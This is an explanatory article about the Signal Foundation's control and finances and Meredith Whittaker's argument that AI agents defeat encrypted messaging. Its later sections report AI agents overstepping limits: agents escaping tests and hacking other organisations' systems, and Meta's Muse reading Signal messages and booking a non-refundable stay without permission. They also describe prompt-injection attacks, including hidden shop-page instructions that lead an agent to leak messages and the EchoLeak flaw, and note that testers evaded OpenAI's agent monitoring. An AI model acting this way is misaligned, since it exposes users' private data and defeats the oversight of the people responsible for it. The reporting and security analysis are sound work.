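# The Signal Foundation and Meredith Whittaker's critique of AI agents and surveillance

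## Signal, its funding and its president

The Signal Technology Foundation, usually called the Signal Foundation, is an American nonprofit that develops Signal, a free app for private messages and calls. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the app, and Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, set up the foundation in 2018. Millions of people use Signal, and billions more rely on its encryption method, the Signal Protocol, because WhatsApp, Google Messages and other services have adopted it.

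Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president since September 2022, is also a prominent critic of the AI industry. She argues that today's AI grew out of the business of collecting data about people, and that the AI agents now being built into phones and computers undo the privacy that encryption provides. Both arguments draw on how Signal works and how it is funded.

### One message from Alice to Bob

Suppose Alice uses Signal to tell Bob that she is seeing a doctor on Friday. Her phone scrambles the message so that only Bob's phone has the key to unscramble it, then sends it to Signal's servers. The servers hold it until Bob's phone is online, deliver it and delete it. This is end-to-end encryption, in which only the devices of the people in a conversation can read the messages. Whittaker and Lund (2023) explain in *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive* that Signal cannot read them because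 users hold the keys.

A messaging company could learn about its users from metadata as well as from the text of their messages. Metadata is data about a message other than its content, such as who wrote to whom and when. A company that sees Alice write to a cancer clinic and then to her sister can probably guess what the messages are about. Signal encrypts much of this metadata too. According to Whittaker and Lund, Signal does not know who is messaging a user and has no access to the user's address book, profile name or photo.

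To show a user which of their contacts use Signal without learning who those contacts are, Signal does the matching inside a protected part of a server's hardware. The server's operator is not supposed to be able to read its contents, an approach now known as confidential computing. At its peak, this feature needed nearly 600 servers and cost more than $2 million a year. Better algorithms and hardware later cut the number of servers to about ten.

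Courts have tested how much user data Signal holds. Signal (2026) published a grand jury subpoena from Washington, DC, for the creation and last connection dates of accounts linked to 37 phone numbers. Seven of the numbers had no account. For 24 others, Signal had nothing from the period in question, and it handed over the dates for the remaining six. Signal was legally compelled to answer, so its response is better evidence than a privacy policy, but the test was narrow because prosecutors requested only those two facts. Signal takes the narrow request as a sign that investigators have learned how little data it has.

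When Alice and Bob message each other, their phones are the endpoints, where messages are decrypted and readable. Signal limits the damage if someone steals the keys from an endpoint. The phones keep replacing their keys as Alice and Bob write to each other, and nobody can work out an old key from a new one. Someone who steals Tuesday's keys therefore cannot decrypt messages recorded on Monday, and loses access again once the phones have agreed on new keys. In November 2026, the security researcher Runa Sandvik noted that researchers at Google had used AI to prove that the protocol works as intended (*About Signal, spyware in Morocco, and Halloween candy*).

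But the ratchet, as Signal calls this mechanism, and the proof both concern messages travelling between phones. Anything with access to Bob's screen can read Alice's message without breaking the encryption. That includes the operating system, the basic software of a device (Windows, Android, iOS or macOS), which draws what every app displays and passes on what the user types.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by reading from and acting in other programs. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has predicted that Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, will be able to do people's Christmas shopping by following their family group chats. In The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, Whittaker says this would require access to her credit card, browser, calendar, home address and Signal messages, and the power to write to her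 siblings on her behalf.

### Who controls Signal

Signal, which is older than its foundation, grew out of two earlier apps, TextSecure and RedPhone, and operated for years with very few resources. Marlinspike, posting as moxie0 (2018), wrote in *Signal Foundation* that the project had averaged 2.3 full-time developers over its life and had never had more than seven staff. The team had turned down venture capital because it thought putting profit first would conflict with putting users first. Another nonprofit, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, collected donations for Signal.

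Acton started the foundation with $50 million and became its executive chairman, while Marlinspike ran the app as chief executive. The two had worked together in 2013 on bringing end-to-end encryption to WhatsApp. According to the Signal Technology Foundation's website, Acton sold WhatsApp to Facebook in 2014 and later left the company over its use of customer data and targeted advertising. In January 2022, Marlinspike announced in *New year, new CEO* (moxie0, 2022) that he was stepping down as chief executive. The team had grown to 30 people by then. Acton took over as interim chief executive and has kept the job.

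The Signal Foundation wholly owns Signal Messenger LLC, which develops the app, and the two file a single tax return. The 2024 return, available on Siviq, a site that republishes the tax filings of American nonprofits, shows that control is concentrated in Acton, the foundation's only member. Some nonprofits have members, who vote somewhat as shareholders do but have no claim on profits. Acton alone elects directors, and he can remove them. He also votes on any sale of the organisation's main assets and on changes to its bylaws. He takes no salary.

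The board has five directors:

- Acton himself
- Whittaker, whose formal title is president of Signal Messenger
- Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that Whittaker co-founded
- Katherine Maher, a former head of the Wikimedia Foundation
- Jay Sullivan, a former product executive at Mozilla, Facebook and Twitter

### Where the money comes from

Whittaker and Lund published an account of Signal's spending in November 2023, partly to show what "free" software costs when nobody sells data to pay for it. Infrastructure cost about $14 million a year. The largest item, at $6 million, was the text messages and calls that verify new users' phone numbers. Around 50 employees cost another $19 million. Whittaker and Lund expected Signal to need about $50 million a year by 2025.

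The foundation spent $38.0 million in 2024, well below that pace, and its income was even lower. The figures below are in millions of dollars. Those for 2024 come from Siviq, and the rest come from ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation*, a page in a public database of tax filings.

| Year | Income | Of which donations | Spending | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.6 | 0 | 5.1 | −4.5 |
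| 2019 | 19.4 | 17.6 | 13.5 | +5.9 |
| 2020 | 14.9 | 13.7 | 21.3 | −6.4 |
| 2021 | 12.8 | 9.9 | 33.1 | −20.4 |
| 2022 | 26.1 | 23.4 | 30.5 | −4.4 |
| 2023 | 35.8 | 22.7 | 35.8 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 29.4 | 21.8 | 38.0 | −8.6 |

In 2024, Signal received $6.4 million in licensing fees, which made up more than a fifth of its total income and most of the income that did not come from donors. Comparable income the year before was $10.3 million. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that Whittaker told a Berlin conference in 2026 that Signal's sole funding comes from donors, a claim that was too strong for 2024, at least.

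The foundation's website describes Acton's money as an investment, while Whittaker and Lund call it a loan. The foundation owed $105.0 million at the end of 2018 but reported liabilities of $38.3 million a year later. At the end of 2024 it listed $33.8 million in loans from officers or directors, without naming the lender in the main return. A reader might conclude that Acton had got most of his money back or had forgiven the debt.

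The foundation may instead still owe the full $105 million. The 2018 loan carried no interest and is due in February 2068, and accountants often record such a loan at what the distant repayment is worth today. During 2024 the balance rose by $876,064, exactly what the foundation booked as interest, a rate of about 2.7 per cent. At that rate, the $32.9 million on the books at the start of 2024 would grow to almost exactly $105 million by February 2068.

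### Does nonprofit status protect privacy?

Whittaker and Lund call Signal's nonprofit form a "structural safeguard". Most free apps rely on what Whittaker calls the surveillance business model, which means earning money by collecting data about people and using it to target or influence them, mainly through advertising. A company with investors will feel pressure to adopt this model when money is tight. Signal has no investors to urge it to trade some privacy for growth.

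No one owns shares in Signal, and no one would get richer if it began to sell data. But a nonprofit that is running out of money can still be tempted by a bad deal. Signal has run a deficit every year since 2020, and at the end of 2024 it held about $27 million in cash and securities, enough to cover roughly three more deficits the size of that year's.

Acton's loan adds little to that pressure if it really is interest-free until 2068. His control matters more, because he alone can replace the board, including Whittaker, and nobody inside the organisation can overrule him. He left Facebook over this issue, which counts in his favour, but his record is weaker protection than a rule would be. Charity Navigator's *Signal Technology Foundation*, a page on a site that rates American charities, marks the foundation down for its loans from officers and gives it full marks for having an audit committee.

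Dependence on donors looks less worrying, because no private donor dominates, at least among those counted under US tax rules. The rules require a charity to add up the amounts by which each large private donor's gifts over five years exceed 2 per cent of the charity's total support. For Signal, that excess was $466,862 out of $91.6 million in donations between 2020 and 2024. But the calculation leaves out gifts made through other public charities, and that money can come from a large donor. Impala's *Signal Technology Foundation*, an entry in a commercial database, lists a single grant of more than $11.2 million in 2024 without naming the donor, which would be half of that year's donations. Grantable's *Signal Technology Foundation*, from a rival database, lists only $6.4 million in grants from all funders between 2020 and 2025, the largest being $2 million from the Musk Foundation. The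 two entries cannot both be complete, and the $11.2 million grant remains unconfirmed.

In 2024 Signal paid Amazon, Google and Microsoft a total of $5.7 million for cloud hosting. Encryption prevents these companies from reading the messages that pass through their machines, but they could raise their prices or withdraw the service. Signal could not easily leave because, as Whittaker and Lund concede, only a handful of the very largest companies can afford to own such a network. Signal therefore depends on some of the firms its president criticises, and she treats this dependence as a symptom of how concentrated the industry has become.

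The technology is probably the stronger safeguard. Signal has no store of readable messages to sell. To start one, it would have to change its app, and outside experts could spot the change because Signal publishes the app's code.

### Meredith Whittaker

Whittaker studied literature and critical theory. She joined Google in 2006 without a computing degree and taught herself what she needed (Strobl, 2026, *Meredith Whittaker*). She later led product and engineering teams there, founded the company's Open Research Group and co-founded M-Lab, a worldwide network that measures internet performance and publishes the results as open data.

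At Google, Whittaker helped lead a group of staff who thought the company was not taking concerns about the harms of AI seriously enough. She was also a central organiser of the 2018 Google Walkout, in which employees protested over the company's handling of sexual harassment. She left Google in July 2019, after 13 years, according to Popular Science's *Signal’s new president is a privacy advocate*.

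She was a research professor at New York University and faculty director of AI Now there. She also served a term as senior adviser on AI to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition. She kept her tie to AI Now after moving to Signal. AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction experts warn* describes her as both Signal's president and the institute's chief adviser. Kak also sits on Signal's board, so AI Now and Signal are not independent sources when they make the same case.

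Whittaker joined Signal's board in 2020 and became president on 12 September 2022, a new post covering strategy, financial stability and public communication. In her announcement, *A Message from Signal's New President* (meredith-signal, 2022), she already called AI that depends on surveillance data a "surveillance derivative".

### Why Signal has no AI assistant

Meta has built its Meta AI assistant into WhatsApp, but Signal has no equivalent. At the Berlin conference, Whittaker said that Signal might consider expanding but would do nothing to compromise its integrity, and that "we're not going to add a bunch of fancy AI features" or go beyond its capabilities. This is a statement of intent and does not bind Signal.

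The reasons follow from Signal's design and budget. An assistant has to read a chat to summarise it. If the model runs on a server, readable text has to leave the phone, and Signal would be handling data it has spent years avoiding. Signal would also have to pay for the computing, when it already runs a deficit and has no advertising revenue. There may be ways around the privacy problem. Marlinspike now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*).

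Signal does use some machine learning. In 2020 it added a tool that finds faces in a photo and blurs them before the user sends it, so someone can share a picture of a protest without exposing the people in it. The detection runs on the phone, and the original picture stays there.

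## Whittaker's case against the AI industry: surveillance, concentration and existential risk

Whittaker's objections to AI go well beyond what an assistant would do to Signal. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, a keynote to a computer security conference in San Diego, Whittaker (2024) traced the AI industry's roots in surveillance to American policy in the 1990s.

### Encryption without privacy

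At the start of the 1990s, American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed government permission to distribute it widely. Police and intelligence agencies wanted to keep the controls because they could not read encrypted messages. But the Clinton administration also wanted people to shop online, and nobody could safely send a card number over the internet without encryption. In 1999, after years of lawsuits and lobbying, the government lifted almost all the controls.

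Two years earlier, in its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, the administration had endorsed advertising as the way to pay for the internet. The framework put no limits on what companies could record about their users. Advertisers want to know whom they are reaching, so in Whittaker's view the framework encouraged surveillance as well as permitting it.

In her view, the result was encryption without much privacy, because companies chose where to use it. They quickly encrypted card payments, but the large email providers did not build in PGP, a program that keeps messages private between sender and recipient. Police could then ask companies for whatever the companies could read. Jessica Burgess, a mother in Nebraska, went to prison after Meta handed over unencrypted Facebook messages about her daughter's abortion.

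Whittaker suspects that officials gave up control of encryption because they expected to get the data from companies instead, though she concedes she has no hard proof. The National Security Agency's BULLRUN programme is consistent with her suspicion but does not confirm it. The agency set up the programme in 2000 to obtain data through technology companies, and to undermine encryption where they did not cooperate.

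The rest of the history is well documented, and Whittaker draws much of it from scholars such as Matthew Crain. It is harder to know what would have happened under a different funding model. She points out that people were also debating public funding and subscriptions at the time. Either might have protected privacy better, but advertising gave free search, email and maps to billions of people, many of whom could not have paid for subscriptions.

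### From advertising to AI

In the early 2010s, researchers found that AI techniques from the late 1980s worked far better with large amounts of data and computing power. Whittaker's example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised objects in photos much more accurately than its rivals. Google soon hired its three creators, and Facebook, now Meta, hired Yann LeCun, whose earlier work AlexNet built on. These advertising companies already had huge stores of data and the data centres to process them. They could also use AI immediately to choose ads and rank news feeds.

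Whittaker therefore describes AI as an extension of the surveillance business. AI makes data more valuable, which gives companies a reason to collect more of it. Companies can also use AI to infer new data about people. A shopper may never tell anyone that she is pregnant, but a company can use a model to infer it from what she buys and act on that inference whether or not it is right.

AlexNet doesn't fit this story well. A team at the University of Toronto trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, using photos that academics had collected from the web. No advertising company supplied the data or the computing power. Whittaker's argument is stronger for the following decade, when the leading models became too expensive for universities to train.

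She also stretches the word "surveillance" when she equates the demand for training data with it. Language models learned mostly from web pages, books and computer code, not from records of what people clicked on. Authors may have good reason to object, but copying a novel is not spying on its author. The word fits much better when people use the models, because they tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages.

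### Who pays for AI now

In June 2024, Whittaker said that training costs put AI companies under deep pressure to earn a return. She described the companies as "promising God and delivering email prompts", according to Axios' *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024). Two years later they were earning revenue, and little of it came from advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, earn most of their income from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use their models. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

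Neither company began in advertising, which counts against the idea that AI simply extends that business. A company whose customers pay it also has less reason to profile them. But most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion that quarter, according to a November 2026 article in The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

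In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test ads on American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It would match the ads to the conversation, but promised not to show conversations to advertisers or sell them data. This is milder than tracking people across the web. Still, when OpenAI needed more money, it turned to advertising, a business in which it had no history, much as one would expect from Whittaker's argument.

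### Confer and the monitoring of users

Marlinspike's chatbot, Confer, is a useful test of whether AI has to involve surveillance. TechCrunch reported in January 2026, in *Moxie Marlinspike has a privacy-conscious alternative to ChatGPT*, that Confer uses confidential computing to run models that other companies have released. Marlinspike says he cannot read his users' chats. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that the big labs could build such a service too, Constantin reports. With most chatbots, he said, the company stores conversations and uses them for training and analysis.

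A company can offer a chatbot without reading what people type into it, as Confer does. But Confer does nothing for people whose writing was used to train the models, or for people whom a bank or employer assesses with AI.

Confer also cannot catch dangerous users the way the large labs do. Marlinspike says the labs score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers. He calls this "larger and more efficient than any other mass surveillance machinery in history". The monitoring is for safety, so a lab that gave up advertising would still have a reason to read its users' chats. Whittaker's argument is mostly about business models and does not cover this reason.

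Marlinspike would rather have labs watch the models, by training narrow models to spot one kind of bad behaviour each and using them to check the general ones. This might catch a model that deceives its developers, but it would probably do less about a person who splits an attack into harmless-looking questions. Watching models is also difficult in practice. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that its testers found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring.

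### Who shapes the research

Companies that own the data and computing power also influence what other people find out about AI. Whittaker calls this industry capture in her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*. Academics who want to work on the most advanced systems need a company's computers, data, grants or a part-time job there. That affects which questions they ask and gives them a reason to avoid criticising the company. Whittaker compares this with the American military's influence over science during the Cold War. She doubts that a publicly funded research cloud would help, because the government would probably rent it from the same companies.

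Google's treatment of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru is the best-known example. Google fired her in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people, according to Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. Google has maintained that she resigned. In a more recent dispute, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside group that tests OpenAI's models, according to the Associated Press's October 2026 report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says that the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns.

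Capture is hard to measure, because a researcher who drops a topic to keep a grant seldom leaves a record of it. It is clearly not complete, since some academics still criticise AI companies in public. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accused the companies of harming their subject. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they objected to the companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. By then, the companies were already influencing what mathematicians worked on.

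### What "open" AI leaves closed

One possible answer to all this is to give AI away. David Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in Nature in 2024, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, that this would not do much to spread power. Companies use the word "open" for several different things:

| What a company releases | What other people can do | What they still cannot do |
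|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learned in training | Run the model on their own machines and adapt it | See what it learned from |
| Training data | Look for private details, copied work and bias | Train a similar model without a great deal of computing power |
| Code, the software for training or running the model | Study and reuse the method | Get the same model without its weights, or the data and computing power to train it |

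Widder, Whittaker and West accept that openness has benefits, since outsiders can examine a model and build on it. But a start-up that downloads a free model will probably rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and reach customers through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, so those companies keep their power even if every model is free.

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. The best are Chinese and are only some months behind the strongest public models. In December 2026, The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Ergo, an American model, passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, at ten times the cost. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the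 cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year.

This weakens the claim that a few companies control who can use AI, since a small service like Confer can offer a capable chatbot without training its own model. But developing the next model is still very expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to the Fortune article on its results. Cheap access to models with last year's abilities gives the public little say over what companies develop next, and on that point Widder, Whittaker and West still look right.

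### Whittaker on existential risk

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper, left Google in the spring of 2023 and warned that AI could soon surpass human intelligence and learn to destroy humanity. He was describing an existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Whittaker told Fast Company that she saw no evidence that the models had "the spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. She argued that talk of extinction was distracting people from the handful of corporations that decide what AI does and whom it serves.

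Hinton had called Gebru's concerns less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker replied that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them, including disabled people and workers in insecure jobs. She also complained that Hinton had not supported colleagues who protested inside Google. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether he is right about AI.

According to Meyer's *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* (2023), Whittaker told an audience in Berlin in June 2023 that nothing suggested AI was about to become a hostile superintelligence, or that it ever would. She also declined to sign that year's two best-known open letters on AI, one calling for a pause in development and the other warning of extinction (NewsBusters, *Signal President Says Big Tech Concern About AI Not In ‘Good Faith’*, 2023).

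Her view had changed little by October 2026. In *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*, a BBC interview with Mohan (2026), she said that fears of AI turning on humanity had no scientific basis and that careless use was the more immediate danger. She cited a CNN report that a chatbot used by American intelligence had invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, which led the US to prepare a military response. She argued that a system that nearly starts a war by mistake cannot count as superintelligent. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) reported that what appears to be the same incident had not been independently verified.

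Whittaker's point about consciousness doesn't address the usual worry. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without feeling anything, and an AI system could do great damage in pursuit of a goal without being conscious. Unplugging the servers works only if someone notices the danger in time, has access to every copy and is willing to lose money. A system can also make foolish mistakes in one area while being extremely capable in another.

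### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after escaping a faulty test environment. *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (Torres, 2026) lists further incidents, including hacks of Australian government sites. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. Torres blames OpenAI for removing the agents' guardrails. Whittaker could fairly call this careless use, but the carelessness mattered because the agents were able to break into other organisations' computers once they had escaped.

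In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Axios also reported that the companies have had trouble containing or controlling these models in internal tests, and that some insiders think training should stop. Outsiders cannot examine the models, so these claims are hard to assess.

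Gebru, like Whittaker, suspects a commercial motive behind such warnings. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argues that executives advertise their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. That may well explain what some executives say, but it does not explain why employees would call for an end to the work that pays them. Pearl (2026) reports in *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI 'Crisis Hotlines' With China* that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, called in December for such hotlines to help keep humans in control, which a commercial motive does not explain either.

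Whittaker also doubts that AI systems can produce much that is new. In June 2026, she said she does not ask them questions because she does not want a system that is "averaging what's already out there" to cut short her own thinking, The Next Web reports.

That October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about whether a list of conditions can all be true at once, grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Many researchers had built results on this assumption, so a system that averaged their work would presumably have repeated it. Instead, one of Anthropic's models found the core of a faster method with no human input, as the company describes in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. OpenAI's refutation came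 with a computer-checked proof.

"Averaging" is therefore a wrong description of what these systems can do, though they still rely on existing work. A committee of experts accepted OpenAI's October proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but said that it lacked proper credit for the human research it rested on (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues). Whittaker's reason for doing her own thinking also still holds, because someone who asks a machine for the answer may learn less than someone who works it out, however good the answer is.

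### Do present harms and existential risk compete?

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and the use of AI in war. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The result may not hold for politicians, who have limited time to address both.

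Some critics take both dangers seriously. Torres fiercely criticizes the AI companies and also warns of extinction, and Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* objects to private companies having so much power over a technology that could cause catastrophes. Some remedies address both dangers. According to Reuters, the European Commission plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents. Whittaker wants this kind of outside scrutiny for large technology companies.

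There are real conflicts, though, over particular safety measures. Publishing a model's weights makes users less dependent on its developer but also lets them remove the safeguards. Monitoring chats may stop someone planning an attack, but the lab has to read many innocent people's conversations to find that person.

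## Why Whittaker says AI agents defeat encryption

Someone could reject everything Whittaker says about advertising and extinction and still accept her objection to AI agents. She argues that encryption gives people little privacy once an agent can read their messages on the phone. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that runs all sorts of errands needs access to many of its user's apps.
2. Signal messages are readable on the phones of the people in a conversation, so an agent there can read them without breaking the encryption.
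3. The agent may store what it reads or send it to a server, where Signal can no longer protect it.
4. An outsider can mislead the agent by planting instructions in text that it reads.
5. One person's agent can therefore expose everyone in the conversation.

Nobody seriously disputes that messages are readable on the phone. The other steps need more support.

### Christmas shopping with Copilot

In June 2026, Whittaker discussed Suleyman's Christmas shopping prediction in an interview for Bloomberg's *The Mishal Husain Show*. The Next Web quotes her list of six things Copilot would need. She did not explain what each one is for, but the purposes are easy to infer.

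| What Copilot would need | What the shopping requires | What else this opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Her Signal messages | Finding out who wants what | Everything else her family has written |
| Her calendar | Knowing when presents have to arrive | Her appointments and travel |
| Her browser | Comparing products and ordering them | Her browsing history and any account she is logged in to |
| Her credit card | Paying | Purchases she did not want |
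| Her home address | Delivery | Where she lives |
| The power to message her siblings | Asking about sizes or sharing the cost | Messages to them in her name |

Access to the chat is the hardest to limit. Suppose Bob lets Copilot read a family chat to find ideas for presents. His sister Alice writes there that she would like a winter coat, and then that she is seeing a doctor on Friday. Copilot has to read both messages to find out which one is about presents.

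Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that Copilot could already type into a browser, click buttons and use someone's history to personalise a purchase. It was still experimental that December, and he admitted that it "doesn't always get it right".

### How the argument developed

Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media interviewed Whittaker about AI's threat to encryption in January 2025, for the podcast episode *Signal's President Meredith Whittaker on Backdoors and AI*. That March, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, she gave the example of an agent that books concert tickets and tells the user's friends. She said it would need access to the user's browser, payment card, calendar and messaging app, and therefore nearly full control of the device. She also said that a model powerful enough to do this would have to run on a company's servers.

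In an essay for The Economist later that year, she accused the companies that make operating systems of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy by building agents into their products, The Next Web reports. In November she suggested a motive, telling Nolan (2025) in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* that companies had spent so much on AI infrastructure that they were rushing out products without proper security checks.

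Whittaker and her Signal colleague Udbhav Tiwari gave the most technical version of the argument in December 2025 in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. They argued that an operating system used to be a fairly neutral manager of a device's resources, but that an agent built into the system, with access to what other apps display, makes the system an active participant under its maker's control. LeVasseur (2026), in a blog post about the talk, also titled *AI Agent, AI Spy*, stresses that surveillance reaches further the deeper it sits in a device. In an app it covers that app's users, while in the hardware it can cover everything that anyone does on the machine.

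At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Whittaker said that the mathematics of encryption was still sound, but that agents were "breaking the blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system, a metaphor she had also used in Austin. Without that barrier, no app can guarantee privacy on its own.

Alongside her remarks, CyberInsider described a case in which the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels for Clawdbot, an open-source agent, that anyone on the internet could reach. Some had no password. One panel exposed the credentials for linking a new device to its operator's Signal account, so anyone who found it could have linked their own device and read the messages. The operators could have avoided this by setting up their panels carefully, but a careless mistake does much more damage when an agent holds the credentials for many accounts.

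### Reuters tests Meta's Muse

Muse, the agent that Meta launched in September 2026, is for everyone, unlike Clawdbot, which was for people willing to set up their own software. People have downloaded Muse more than 10 million times. It is an app, so it depends on the permissions users give it.

On 18 November 2026, Reuters published an investigation by Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. Paul had reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". Reuters described this post to staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute and worked with them to reproduce the access. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device:

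- **Android phone:** Muse got the text through its permission to read notifications.
- **Mac:** Muse combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools, which exist to help people with disabilities use their computers.
- **iPhone:** The same requests failed, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*.

In the tests, Muse read Signal messages that the phone or Mac had already decrypted, and never broke Signal's encryption. On both devices, it also bypassed Connector, Meta's tool for linking Muse to other apps, by using permissions from the initial setup.

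Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) includes Meta's fuller reply that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm this in their settings. But a second employee had found that Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default. Meta says its staff use different versions of Muse from the public, which might explain the conflict.

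The testers were not neutral, since Signal competes with Meta's WhatsApp and Whittaker advises AI Now. But Meta did not deny that Muse could read the messages, only that it could do so without permission. A bigger limitation is that the testers asked Muse to read Signal, whereas the employee said it had done so unasked. The tests confirm that Muse can access the messages, but they don't show how often it does so unasked.

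Some of the other posts may describe invented information rather than leaks. Muse gave one employee the balances of two bank accounts, though the employee had never discussed banking with it. Meta says many such messages were hallucinations, meaning the model made them up. Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to anyone.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can also get an agent to expose messages through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it, worded so that the agent follows it as an instruction. This is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but the training does not always work.

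Bob's agent might open a shop's page to buy Alice's coat. If the page contains hidden instructions for AI assistants to pass on their users' recent messages, Bob will not notice them, but the agent may obey. The attack requires an agent that can read private messages, reads text from strangers, and can send information out, as a shopping agent does. A tool that only summarises a chat on the phone and cannot send anything is much safer.

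Whittaker considers prompt injection the most likely first way for attackers to get at encrypted messengers, The Next Web reports. Researchers at Aim Security found a prompt injection flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. According to Splunk, a security software company, attackers could have used it to extract sensitive data without the victim clicking on anything. The attack could start with an email. EchoLeak makes Whittaker's view plausible, though the flaw was in office software and not in Signal.

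### Do an agent's mistakes add up?

Notes on the Congress talk in Learning Library, a collection of video summaries, also include the argument that small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting every step right is about 60 per cent for ten steps and 21 per cent for thirty. Shopping for a large family could easily take thirty steps.

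The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that any mistake ruins the task and that the agent never notices one. Real agents check their work, so one that puts the wrong size of coat in the basket can correct it before paying. If an agent fixes four mistakes out of five, the remaining error rate is 1 per cent a step, and it completes thirty steps 74 per cent of the time. Mistakes also tend to cluster, since an agent may get most of the steps wrong if it misunderstands the request and all of them right if it doesn't.

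Agents have also improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent. If an agent had an independent 5 per cent chance of error at each step, it would complete a hundred-step project less than 1 per cent of the time. That simple calculation is therefore a poor guide to what the best agents can do, although Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half of the projects.

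Checking helps less when an action is hard to undo. Constantin reports that one Meta employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Similarly, Alice can't take back news that an agent has sent to the wrong relative. But reliability is secondary for privacy, because even an agent that never made a mistake would have read the whole chat.

### Can one person consent for everyone?

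Meta defended Muse by saying that its users had agreed to the access. This is a reasonable answer for the user's own data, as long as the user understood the request. Someone who lets an app read notifications may not realise that this includes the text of Signal messages.

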